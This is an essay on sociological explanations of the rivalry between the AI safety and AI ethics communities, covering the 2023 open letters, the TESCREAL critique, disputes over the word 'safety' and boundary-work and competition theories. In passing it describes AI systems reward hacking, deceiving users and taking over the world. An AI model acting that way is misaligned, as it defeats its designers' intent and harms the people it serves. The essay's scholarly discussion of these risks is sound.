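# Sociological explanations of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics

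## The two communities and how their quarrel became public

AI safety and AI ethics are research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do and how to prevent it. People in AI safety worry mainly about loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from increasingly capable systems, while people in AI ethics worry mainly about fairness, accountability, power and the harms of systems already in use. Both communities want someone to restrain the companies that build AI, but they have treated each other as rivals for much of the past decade, and since 2023 they have done so in open letters and the national press.

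The border between the two communities is loose. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), describes the difference as "mostly one of emphasis". Häggström has tried to work on both sides, though he says his heart is in AI safety. Many writers also say "AI alignment" when they mean the safety side. Strictly, alignment is one problem within AI safety, that of giving a system goals that match those of the people it serves.

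### What each community works on

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen to people if they built a machine far more capable than themselves. In Häggström's account of the core argument, engineers can build a machine that vastly exceeds humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless they align its goals closely with human values, the machine may pursue quite different goals at human expense. This could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a danger people in the field call existential risk.

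In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and five co-authors turned the worry into engineering tasks. They wanted to prevent unintended side effects and "reward hacking", which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the designers intended. They also asked how people can supervise work too extensive for them to check, how a system can explore without doing damage, and how it can keep behaving well when conditions differ from its training.

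Andrus, Dean and colleagues noted in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) that the field still had no conference of its own. Its researchers met at workshops within large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have organised its best-known public appeals.

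Effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety. Its members try to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Longtermists see preventing extinction as a priority because so many people could live in the future. If, for illustration, that number is ten trillion, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation, which hardly any ordinary charity could match. People can worry about AI without this reasoning, since an extinction in the next few decades would also kill the eight billion people alive now. Even so, critics of AI safety have often targeted longtermism.

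AI ethics has different origins. Roytburg and Miller list critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how technical work depends on its social setting. Andrus and colleagues trace one technical branch, fair machine learning, to data-mining researchers who became aware in the 2000s that data-driven systems can be biased. Interest grew quickly after the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* in 2016, an investigation of racial inequalities in the software that American courts used in decisions about defendants. A workshop at ICML developed into FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which is now the community's main meeting place.

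Researchers in fair machine learning typically study whether a classifier treats similar people alike, or whether it makes more errors about one group than another. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so choosing among them is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. Other researchers in AI ethics study privacy, the labour behind AI products, or whether the police should use facial recognition at all. Research institutes such as AI Now in New York work on these questions outside the technology companies. Andrus and colleagues contrast AI safety, which starts from the danger of extinction, with fair machine learning, which starts from the danger of inequity.

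The two communities' work overlaps more than their starting points suggest. AI ethics researchers want people affected by an automated decision to understand it, and AI safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings, so both study why these systems are opaque. Both also ask how humans can reliably supervise them. Häggström sees the continuity most clearly in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where a single model can both repeat racist text and deceive its users.

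Roytburg and Miller name the standing complaint each side has about the other. The "distraction argument" against AI safety is that a focus on improbable future disasters draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is harming today. The "scoping argument" against AI ethics is that its researchers call for justice or inclusivity in terms too general for an engineer to build anything from.

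### From a specialist dispute to a public one

Writers first described the divide as one between near-term and long-term concerns. In October 2016 Seth Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophic risk, reported that many AI researchers disliked the attention going to superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018) later named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed ways to reconcile them in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the two sets of issues are connected in many ways and that researchers on each side have good reasons to care about the other.

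Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted the distinction itself. They found that people who said "long-term" were mixing up four things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects lie, how uncertain those effects are, and how extreme. These don't always go together. An algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, a problem that fits neither camp. They also thought that seeing two camps led people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for instance, had answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument does not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone recorded hostility in both directions, since some on the long-term side held that their problems dwarfed everyone else's. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute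 summarised their paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* and called the divide both sore and artificial.

All this took place among specialists. In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, explained the dispute to Vox's general readers. She described "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other", in a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), and pointed out that they often worked on similar problems.

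Three months later Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist on leave at OpenAI, told a student audience in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that AI ethics and AI alignment were "two communities that despise each other", a line that people still repeat. He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, tiny rebel groups in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* that both oppose Rome but hate each other more. Aaronson added that AI ethics people were almost all on the political left, while alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. He had worked on AI safety for five months by then, and he said he was radically oversimplifying. His remark is better evidence of how the divide looked to a newcomer than of how members of either group felt.

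The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in late March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. That paper, a founding text of the ethics side, criticizes the race to build ever larger language models.

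The four researchers who wrote the parrots paper objected to the letter. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". All four then signed a joint reply (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*), published on 31 March by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also called longtermism a "dangerous ideology". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later included it in TESCREAL, an acronym they coined to criticise a family of such ideas (Prospect). The four wanted regulators to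 address the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

The two documents agree more than their tone suggests. The letter called for outside audits, liability for harm and new regulators, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. The parrots authors agreed, adding only that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money should not make them either. They differed over the letter's central remedy, a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) made clear that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, which were the systems whose harms the parrots authors had listed. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the moratorium as common ground between the communities, which seems generous given the parrots authors' reply. A paper from later that year, *Don't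 slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), treats the episode as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict".

The quarrel continued in May, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to warn about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), the leaders of the biggest AI companies had not signed the March letter, which called for a six-month pause.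 The May statement asked nothing specific of them, so their signatures made it easier to suspect a public-relations exercise. Brauner and Chan, two signatories, replied in TIME that most of those who signed were academics outside industry, and that the objection they heard most often was instead that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The Center for AI Safety had written in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering.

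In June the editors of *Nature* took a side, under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines*. Both have directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were not neutral. They argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before it is safe to ignore.

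The old labels have since become less accurate. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" because many people at the leading laboratories now expect the decisive systems within years. The Future of Life Institute has broadened its appeals, joining the youth organisation Encode Justice in an October 2023 letter about both present harms and emerging threats. Its September 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents drew more than 134,000 signatures, and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 covers jobs and the concentration of power as well as safety. Yet in December 2025 Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers still seldom publish together. The AI safety community is now also divided over whether to halt work on superintelligence, and one contributor to the forum thread *Which side of the AI safety community are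 you in?* was glad to see the alliance between its two sides dissolve.

### The puzzle, and what would count as a fair answer

The two communities became rivals even though they shared many concerns and wanted to restrain the same companies. (Bender rejects the word "schism" because it suggests that they once belonged together.) Sociologists and psychologists who study groups offer three explanations. The first is boundary work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for the rhetoric people use to mark some work as legitimate expertise and other work as outside it. On this account, dismissing a concern as "sci-fi" protects the speaker's own authority. The second is competition for attention, standing and money, which are all scarce, so each community sees the other's gain as its own loss, whether or not it is. The third comes from social identity theorists, who hold that belonging to a group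 becomes part of a person's self-image, so members favour their own side and think worse of the other even when little is at stake. A fourth and simpler explanation is that the two communities disagree about what AI will do and which harms matter most.

The first three explain what people say by something other than the evidence for it, but this does not show that what they say is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the genetic fallacy. In a 2022 survey, for example, machine-learning researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans lose control of AI and humanity ends as a result. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reports that the organisation behind the survey, AI Impacts, had received support from four groups with ties to effective altruism. This gives readers a good reason to check the wording of the question and how many people answered,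 but it does not show that the risk is smaller than 10 percent. Origins do matter to some extent, because if a person would have come to hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is poor evidence for it, though not evidence against it.

Both sides have been quick to explain each other's views this way. Mitchell said the pause letter promoted priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Häggström argues at length for his own belief that existential risk is real, but he finds the ethicists' counterarguments so weak that he looks for psychological reasons why they persist in them.

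In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued that the same types of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones, a principle he called symmetry. If a sociologist suspects that donors influence what AI safety researchers worry about, she should also ask who pays for AI ethics and what its researchers need to say to get hired. If she thinks that AI ethicists resent losing attention, she should look for the same resentment among AI safety researchers in the years when nobody listened to them. Larry Laudan and some other philosophers objected that when someone believes something for good reasons, those reasons are enough to explain the belief. That may be right where everyone knows who had the good reasons. But nobody has yet settled how likely an existential catastrophe is, so the sociologist has to ask about evidence and social pressure on both sides, rather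 than start by assuming that one side simply followed the evidence.

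## Boundary work as an explanation

Philosophers of science spent much of the twentieth century looking for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that evidence could, in principle, refute any scientific theory. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed to norms that scientists share, such as organised scepticism. Critics kept finding that some non-scientific work had these features and some science lacked them. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) pointed out that people still draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the American National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. He therefore asked how scientists persuade others to draw the line in a particular place, and what they gain from it.

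His answer was boundary work. Scientists who address the public or politicians contrast flattering characteristics of science with those of a rival, who then looks like an outsider. If they succeed, they gain authority, jobs, money and freedom from interference. If people who study AI are doing the same thing, much of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is about who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI.

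### Gieryn's three cases

The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public support for science, but the clergy and engineers were obstacles. The clergy influenced what universities taught, and the government asked the Church to call national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Many Britons also thought that self-taught mechanics had built the railways and telegraphs without help from science. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering, asking his audience what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had. Gieryn calls this form of boundary work expansion, because Tyndall was claiming authority in areas that other people controlled.

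Expulsion, which Gieryn calls "monopolization", happens between people who all claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists and their allies said that Combe was pursuing religious and political ambitions, that his theory was too vague to refute, and that he appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds beforehand, and he compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

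Scientists who already have authority use boundary work to protect their autonomy. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting openly published American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied in a report that basic research in universities contributed very little to the leak, and blamed espionage and equipment sales. Elsewhere in the report, when arguing for funding, the panel described basic research as essential to technological progress.

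Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both theoretical and practical, so Tyndall could honestly stress either side, and his interests influenced which side he stressed and when. The anatomists had careers to protect, but they were also right that nobody can read character from the skull.

### Abbott and the fight over problems

Gieryn expected disciplines and specialties within science to use the same rhetoric against each other. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argues that professional groups compete for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a type of problem. New technology or social change can weaken one profession's control over a problem, or create a new problem that no profession controls yet. One group may then take over, as psychotherapists took people's personal troubles from the clergy, or the rivals may reach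 a settlement, as lawyers and accountants did. Professions claim jurisdiction in the legal system, in public opinion and in the workplace, and a group may win in one and lose in another.

Professions compete using abstract knowledge. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes Abbott's claim that only a group with an abstract system of knowledge can redefine its problems, "defend them from interlopers, and seize new problems". A beautician may hold a licence but cannot redefine dermatology as a branch of beauty. Experts who can describe many different problems as cases of one thing can claim all of them as part of their field.

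No field had an established claim to "AI risk" when governments started to ask about it. Safety researchers describe it as a problem of controlling capable systems, and ethics researchers describe it as a problem of power and accountability. Each description is abstract enough to cover most of the other side's subject. Safety researchers can treat biased decisions as a small case of a system pursuing the wrong goal, and ethics researchers can treat an uncontrollable system as an extreme case of an unaccountable company.

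### Expelling the rival

The most elaborate attempt to expel AI safety is Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven overlapping movements that have been popular in Silicon Valley. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, because these movements supplied the goal. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and think they inherited its ideas about intelligence. They also think the movements' members pair a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse. In their view, talk of safety helps companies avoid accountability.

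Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. Engineers test a component against a specification of what it is for. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can say what it would mean to test it for safety, and researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Jaiswal (2025) features this point prominently in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A reader could accept the argument without any view about eugenics.

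The historical part of the pair's argument is the boundary work. In TIME's paraphrase, they find links to "debunked pseudosciences like eugenics", and anyone who accepts this has a reason to stop treating AI safety researchers as experts. The anatomists did something similar when they turned from Combe's measurements to his religious ambitions.

Critics of the argument object to both the label and the inference. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, describes the beliefs as a loosely connected group and questions whether the label is informative. The bundle includes people who are racing to build AGI and people who want governments to prohibit it, so membership can't by itself explain either position. Gebru and Torres can answer that fear of catastrophe drives people to try to build AGI first, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did cite the danger as a reason for building it themselves.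 But many who fear AGI have not tried to build it. Critics also say that the inference commits the genetic fallacy, because it judges a concern by its origins, and that it doesn't apply to people such as Hinton, who came to fear AI by another route. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the belief that all AI safety practitioners are strong longtermists among the "oversimplified narratives" that survive when the two sides avoid each other.

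Shorter dismissals work in the same way. Mittelstadt and Wachter's phrase about sci-fi dressed up as science repeats the anatomists' complaint about theories that nobody can test. Calling a claim about what AI can do "hype" presents it as advertising and the person making it as a salesman. Gebru criticised a *New York Times* article on large language models in these terms, and its author, Steven Johnson, answered that "taking LLMs seriously is not just 'AI hype'", as The Markup recorded beside its interview with her. Both labels can be accurate. They become boundary work when they replace an answer to the claim, because a reader who accepts the label will not ask whether the claim is true.

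Safety writers' dismissals are usually about relevance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give as examples the claims that ethics researchers are "AI capability deniers" and that their problems are "non-technical" and don't bear on humanity's long-term future. They don't attribute either claim to a named writer, so it's hard to judge how common such remarks are. Two prominent people have put the point more mildly on the record. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, quotes both men as evidence of how AI safety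 ranks harms.

Ranking a subject lower differs from expulsion. Neither Tegmark nor Hinton denied that ethics researchers understand bias, whereas the anatomists denied that Combe understood the brain. But a minister with time for only one adviser may treat a lower ranking as expulsion. Some safety researchers want the ethicists' help. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker tells colleagues that the ethics community has "a lot of relevant expertise" on governance and that hardly anyone in AI safety understands it.

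Each side seems to criticize the other for lacking what it has more of itself. Ethics researchers have university posts and their own conference, so they call their rivals unscientific. Safety researchers have closer ties to the AI laboratories, so they call theirs non-technical. Gieryn found the same pattern in Tyndall, though a few quotations can only suggest that it holds here.

### The contest over the word "safety"

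Both sides have also tried to expand by claiming the word "safety". One account is *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute who belongs to the community worried about extinction. According to this account, the community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked so well that people with no interest in extinction began to call themselves safety researchers. Some in the community then popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of the original term. Much as Gieryn would expect, the community widened its boundary when it needed respectability and narrowed it again when newcomers arrived.

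Outsiders started to claim the word "safety" in 2023, when it began to attract money. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science*. They noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models, and that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with existing harms. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that AI safety needed a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Data & Society made the same claim in a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, which adds that safety engineers have long worked this way.

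Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly were different projects and needed different names. He said most people working on bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were now broadening the word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute only asked people to be precise, and to say "deepfakes" if they meant deepfakes. Nelson answered that academics and the companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms from the start, with a broad definition, and that the people now narrowing it were changing its meaning. Both sides thus claim to use the word in its original sense.

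Yudkowsky's guess fits some proposals badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also want a broader field, but Kirk-Giannini has himself published on catastrophic risk from AI. They compare three ways of deciding what belongs to AI safety:

- On the Safety Conception, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- On the Catastrophic Conception, it belongs only, or mainly, if the harm is a catastrophe caused by future systems.
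- On the Engineering Conception, it belongs if it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

They find that many researchers accept the Safety Conception when asked but work by one of the narrower ones. They prefer the Safety Conception for two reasons. It explains why such different projects belong to one field, whereas the Engineering Conception would exclude even Bostrom's theoretical work. Adopting it would also reduce more harm, since funders could judge each project on its merits. They write that a field's boundaries help determine whom the public treats as experts, and that researchers on social harms should take part in political conversations about AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly argue for a pluralistic field that people can join without worrying about extinction.

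Some ethics researchers distrust the invitation. On 1 November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Brian Chen of Data & Society objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the speech still centred policy on "safe AI". Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition gives good reason for unease, because it leaves questions about who may legitimately hold power, and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, to other fields. An ethicist could reply that if governments consult only safety researchers, they will hear about the harms but not about the injustice.

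Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that whoever defines safety decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They draw on Gebru and Torres to explain why racism against Black people is treated as bias. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

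Part of this result follows from the method. The model had to give every paper a single class, and its instructions defined work on discrimination as ethics, so a paper about race could hardly count as safety. The method doesn't so easily explain why only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. This suggests that researchers who study racial harm avoid the word "safety" too, either because they reject it or because they don't expect to be welcome in the safety field. The paper also examined the frameworks in which AI companies set out the dangers that would trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control but not discrimination, though Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions.

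### Keeping politics and money out

Both sides draw boundaries to protect their independence, as the National Academy panel did in 1982. The parrots authors' objection to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money separates independent scholars from sponsored ones and counts most of the ethics community as independent. On the safety side, the threat to independence is politics. After the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee discussed the scope of AI safety in March 2024, one attendee told Albergotti of a worry that mixing content moderation with bioweapons would make safety synonymous with "woke AI". Safety researchers also draw such lines among themselves. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the former research director recalls a colleague saying, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

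This form of boundary work explains the distance between the two communities better than the anger between them. A researcher who wants to stay out of politics has a reason to ignore the other community but no reason to attack it.

### A government draws the line

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's remit was already contentious. In 2024 Nelson complained to Albergotti that Britain had narrowed safety to "technical issues concerning future advanced AI systems", while American policy also covered consumer fraud, surveillance of workers and young people's mental health.

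Ministers now placed the best-known subject in AI ethics outside the institute's work. In Gieryn's cases, experts argue over a boundary and an official body then chooses between them. Tyndall, for example, spent sixteen years as the Board of Trade's scientific adviser on lighting Britain's lighthouses. The Board preferred its engineers, who already held high civil posts, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882. Ministers went further than the Board, because they redefined the subject as well as choosing among the advisers.

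AI safety researchers probably did not win this round, since the government also removed the word "safety". The former research director quoted above thinks that the Trump administration and technology interests had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss worries about both unemployment and extinction, and that this led to "some rebranding as 'AI security'". If so, the attendee at the advisory committee had foreseen the danger. An ethicist could answer that the government dropped the harms that were awkward for it. Neither explanation depends on officials having compared the evidence on bias with the evidence on catastrophe, and the announcement made no such comparison.

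### Why this boundary is a hostile one

Boundary work can't by itself explain hostility, because every field draws boundaries and few of these lead to open letters. Physicists and chemists, for example, have disputed borders for two centuries without calling each other's work dangerous. Hostility is uneven even within AI, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 of 3,555 papers as "radical confrontation".

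A defender of the account can reply that hostility follows when an outside authority chooses whom to consult. Physicists and chemists have their own departments, so neither needs a third party to rule against the other. All of Gieryn's cases involved such a third party, whether a government asking for prayers, a university filling a chair or legislators deciding what scientists might publish. AI safety and AI ethics coexisted fairly quietly while, as Albergotti notes, researchers on bias saw themselves as working in a separate field. Then governments began to appoint advisers on "AI risk" as a single subject, and both communities applied. The two communities could talk when there was nothing to award. On 16 and 17 November 2023, a fortnight after the British government's AI Safety Summit, researchers from both met at Stanford University, and Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*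 (2024) records a search for common ground. In March 2025 Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, published a *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which acknowledges the past conflict and looks for overlap.

The timing only partly supports this reply. Crawford's complaint about superintelligence dates from 2016 and Piper's article on the two camps from August 2022, both before any government had set up an AI safety institute. One could answer that newspapers and technology companies were already choosing whom to listen to, but some such audience nearly always exists, so this answer risks making the account impossible to disprove. The people who attended the Stanford workshop had also chosen to go, and may have been friendlier to begin with.

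### What would count against it

The boundary-work explanation is also flexible enough to fit opposite moves. When Yudkowsky narrows the word "safety," he seems to be protecting his field, and when Nelson broadens it, she seems to be expanding hers. Testing the explanation requires looking at when people draw these boundaries and for which audience.

If the account is right, the same person should describe the field differently to different audiences, as Tyndall did, and should attack rivals' credentials more in testimony and newspaper articles than in technical papers. Hostility should rise when a government or a large funder is about to appoint advisers, and fall once each side has secure territory, perhaps through the kind of division of labour that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". Researchers should also fight over whichever label carries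 authority, so British researchers who want to be consulted should begin to argue about what "security" includes. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, concludes that his theory can show where rivals will fight over jurisdiction but not how the fight will end.

The boundary-work account would be weaker if attacks on credentials were as common in specialist papers as in front of ministers. It would also be weaker if people kept the same definition of safety when a different one would bring them money or influence, or if they changed their view of the other side when the evidence changed but their prospects did not. Another finding against it would be that researchers with secure posts, who want nothing from any government, are as hostile in private as the people who testify.

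## Competition for attention, money and standing as an explanation

Competition theorists hold that the AI safety and AI ethics communities are hostile to each other because they want the same scarce attention, money and standing. Psychologists call this realistic conflict theory, the idea that groups grow hostile when they compete for goods that only one of them can have. Muzafer Sherif's experiment with boys at a summer camp showed this kind of hostility. Häggström thinks that competition for attention and resources, whether real or only perceived, is the most salient feature of the quarrel between the two communities.

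### Why attention is scarce

In the best-known account, *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treat public attention as a scarce resource for which the promoters of different problems compete in "public arenas". Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008), lists legislatures, courts, news media, films, campaign groups, the research community and private foundations among these arenas. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which limits how many problems it can handle at once. For example, a newspaper has limited space, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has a limited budget.

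Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, estimated some of these limits. An American network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. When pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Zhu thought this last limit mattered most, because people can't deal with many issues at once, however much news is available to them. Maratea found a similar limit with blogs. The internet had room for any number of complaints, but readers and journalists concentrated on a few well-known sites.

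The problems that win public attention aren't necessarily the worst ones. Hilgartner and Bosk name five things that help: a dramatic presentation, novelty, backing from political and economic interests, a good fit with how an arena such as the press or a legislature works, and a link to wider cultural preoccupations. Extinction caused by AI does well on most of these. It is dramatic, films have made it familiar, and in May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies endorsed the concern. A story about a biased credit-scoring model is less novel because similar stories have already appeared. An ethics researcher can therefore explain the coverage of extinction without conceding that it deserves so much. A safety researcher can explain the coverage of algorithmic bias in 2016 in the same way, since ProPublica could show readers real defendants while safety researchers could offer only thought experiments.

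Attention is limited, but that doesn't prove that AI safety and AI ethics take it from each other. Zhu compared news coverage of the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession with opinion polls over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. News about the war drew away people who had worried about the deficit, and news about the deficit drew away people who had worried about the war. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about the economic consequences. He counted four of the six relationships among the issues as competitive, though two of those four were not statistically significant. He also cites a study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of one disease either had no effect on attention to the others or increased it. AI safety and AI ethics seem more like related diseases than like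 a war and a budget deficit, since a journalist writing about extinction has an obvious reason to mention bias.

### Why scholars compete

Scholars also compete for each other's attention. In *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, the sociologist Randall Collins (2002) draws on his comparative history of philosophers in Europe and Asia. He found that a thriving field nearly always has at least two rival positions, usually three or more, and rarely as many as six. He calls this the law of small numbers. Collins writes on his blog that when more than six schools flourish at once, several fail to recruit followers and die out in the next generation.

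Collins argues that the people who lose out are bitter partly because they are often right about their own merit. Schopenhauer lectured in Berlin in 1820, when students were flocking to Hegel. Hardly anyone noticed him, and he attacked Hegel savagely. Collins also thinks that people resent their closest rivals most. In the 1970s a new school of sociologists, the ethnomethodologists, fought less with their opposites in the discipline than with their nearest predecessors, the symbolic interactionists. The symbolic interactionists replied both that the new ideas were absurd and that they had thought of them first. Critics have made both complaints about AI safety, though the complaints came from different people. Mittelstadt and Wachter talked of science fiction, and Nelson said that others had been working on safe algorithms from the start.

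Collins leaves open how far the natural sciences follow his pattern. A field with room for three to six positions has room for both AI safety and AI ethics. The law of small numbers is therefore a better explanation of why some scholars in any field are bitter than of why these two communities fight. Politics may have less room for both. Zhu quotes a political scientist as saying that politicians often "prefer to deal with one problem at a time".

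Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" to describe how scientists who already have prestige find it easier to get resources and publicity, which bring more prestige. He took the name from the Gospel verse that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given", as the MIT Press Reader's *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect* recounts. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he held the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and his warning made headlines around the world. He had won the award for building neural networks, though, and ethics researchers had been publishing warnings about such systems for years. That August, *Rolling Stone* ran an article titled "These women tried to warn us about AI", which Häggström cites.

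### Which goods two communities can share

Of the three, money is the easiest to share, because the total can grow even though each grant goes to one applicant. Donors who came to AI because they fear extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case their donations to AI safety take nothing from AI ethics. But when a government programme has a fixed budget, every project it funds on one side displaces one on the other.

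Public attention is harder to share on any given day, since a newspaper has one front page. Over a year it is more flexible, because one article can cover both extinction and bias, and AI coverage can take space from other subjects.

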